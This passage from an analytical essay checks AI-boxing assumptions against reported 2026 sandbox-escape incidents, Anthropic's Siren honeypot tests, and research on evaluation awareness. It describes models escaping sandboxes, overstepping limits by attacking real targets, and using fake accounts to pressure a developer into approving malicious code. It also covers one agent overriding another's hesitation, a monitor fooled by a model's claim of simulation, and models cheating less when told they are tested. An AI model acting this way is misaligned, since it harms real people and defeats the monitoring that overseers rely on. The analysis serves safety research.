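Chalmers worried that an AI raised in a simulated world might work out that there was something outside it. In these incidents, by contrast, the models were already outside a simulation and had good evidence of it, but insisted that they were in one.

His proposal relied on the AI's ignorance of the outside world, but an AI that believes nothing around it is real has no reason to be careful. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet. Developers who routinely tell their models that everything is an exercise may be teaching them to use this excuse.

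The incidents also weaken assumption 3, that the AI has to know its situation. An AI may need that knowledge to plan an escape, but it could stray through an opening and do damage without recognising that it has left.

### Pressure on a real person

In these incidents, AI agents got out by the technical route, through software flaws and a wrong setting, without persuading any keeper. The closest case to the human route was a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

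In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The developer was not guarding the AI and did not know that one was involved. But deciding which code to let into a project is rather like a gatekeeper's job, and the model evidently treated the developer as one more obstacle. An AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to try manipulating people, or to think of approaching someone who has had no warning.

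In two cases, one AI system persuaded another, which is a serious concern for any plan to have one AI guard another. During the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's agents paused because it thought the next action was unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a deadline of a few minutes, and the first agent treated this as permission. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor raised no alarm because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, did catch the behaviour reliably.

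### Siren

A handful of incidents cannot show how often a model would leave, since each depended on an unusual mistake. For Anthropic's Siren test, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) deliberately weakened the sandboxes. They gave Claude models routine tasks inside them and placed something outside that would help to finish the task. They neither told the models to leave nor gave them permission to.

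*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes a test with 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some instructions add pressure, such as urgency. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one so that no real system is at risk, and the models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's newest models, the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2, reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They differed much more from earlier models in how often they misused what they found, meaning that they used it without reasonable grounds to think they were allowed to. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also gives this range for the newest models. So when one of them reached or tried to reach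 outside, it went on to misuse something roughly 2% to 8% of the time.

The most interesting result for the dispute about motives came when Anthropic described the sandbox to the models, told them what was off limits and asked them to stop and report if they lacked access. These instructions reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and automatically checked each action, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Models determined to get out would be unlikely to have given up because they were told the rules, unless they were hiding their determination.

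Siren can't fully separate the two views, because there is always something useful outside the sandbox. A sharper test would include sandboxes with an obvious way out but nothing outside that helped with the task. The sceptics would predict that models almost never leave these sandboxes, while someone who believes that AI systems value access because it is generally useful would predict that they sometimes do.

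Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better, though it suspects training them to respect boundaries helped. It also cautions that the results don't show how likely the same behavior is in ordinary use. They could overstate the danger, since every scenario presents a temptation, or understate it, since the models may have known they were being tested.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Before any of the July incidents came to light, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might be weakening the results of the alignment tests.

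Anthropic uses tools that inspect a model's internal activity to judge whether it is treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in one set of audits, Mythos 5.2 was judged to do this in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying very little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

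*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these findings very tentative, and they cover a single task, but a model that cheats about a fifth as often when told it is being tested is difficult to evaluate.

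A rough calculation shows what this could mean for Siren. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of scenarios and never misuses anything in those. If *m* is the overall rate of misuse, the rate when it does not recognise the test is

*m* / (1 − *a*)

With *m* at 1.6% and *a* at 43%, the hidden rate is about 2.8%, not much worse than 1.6%. If the model recognised the test 95% of the time, the hidden rate would be 32%, higher than the rate measured for Mythos 5. The 43% comes from different audits, so neither result should be read as an estimate. A low measured rate is good news only if the model often fails to recognise the test, or behaves the same when it recognises it.

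XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's tests because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. A model that thinks its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, but one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise has a reason to hack. Anthropic's models used the belief that they were in an exercise to excuse attacks on real companies. With a boxed superintelligence, awareness of honesty tests would be the greater worry, because the AI might behave well only while its keepers watched. None of the models in these incidents seems to have been doing that.

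### The assumptions checked against the incidents

The table compares the six assumptions from the start with what happened in July at OpenAI and in Anthropic's four incidents.

| Assumption | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI is superintelligent | No | No |
| 2. It wants something outside the box | Yes: test answers, and above all information about the scorer | Only in a sense: it wanted to finish the exercise, which it usually took to include whatever it could reach |
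| 3. It knows its situation | Largely: agents knew that they were exceeding their task | Mostly not: models took the real internet, or a real target, for part of the exercise |
| 4. It has a channel | Yes, a service that supplied software | Yes, an internet connection that people believed was closed |
| 5. Someone or something can open the box | Previously unknown software flaws | A misconfiguration |
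| 6. Its keepers cannot see what it intends | No: the agents wrote down their intentions, but the monitors were not running | Partly: keepers could read the reasoning, but Mythos 5's account of its situation was unreliable |
| Did it persuade a human gatekeeper? | No, and agents vetoed a proposal to email an outsider | No |
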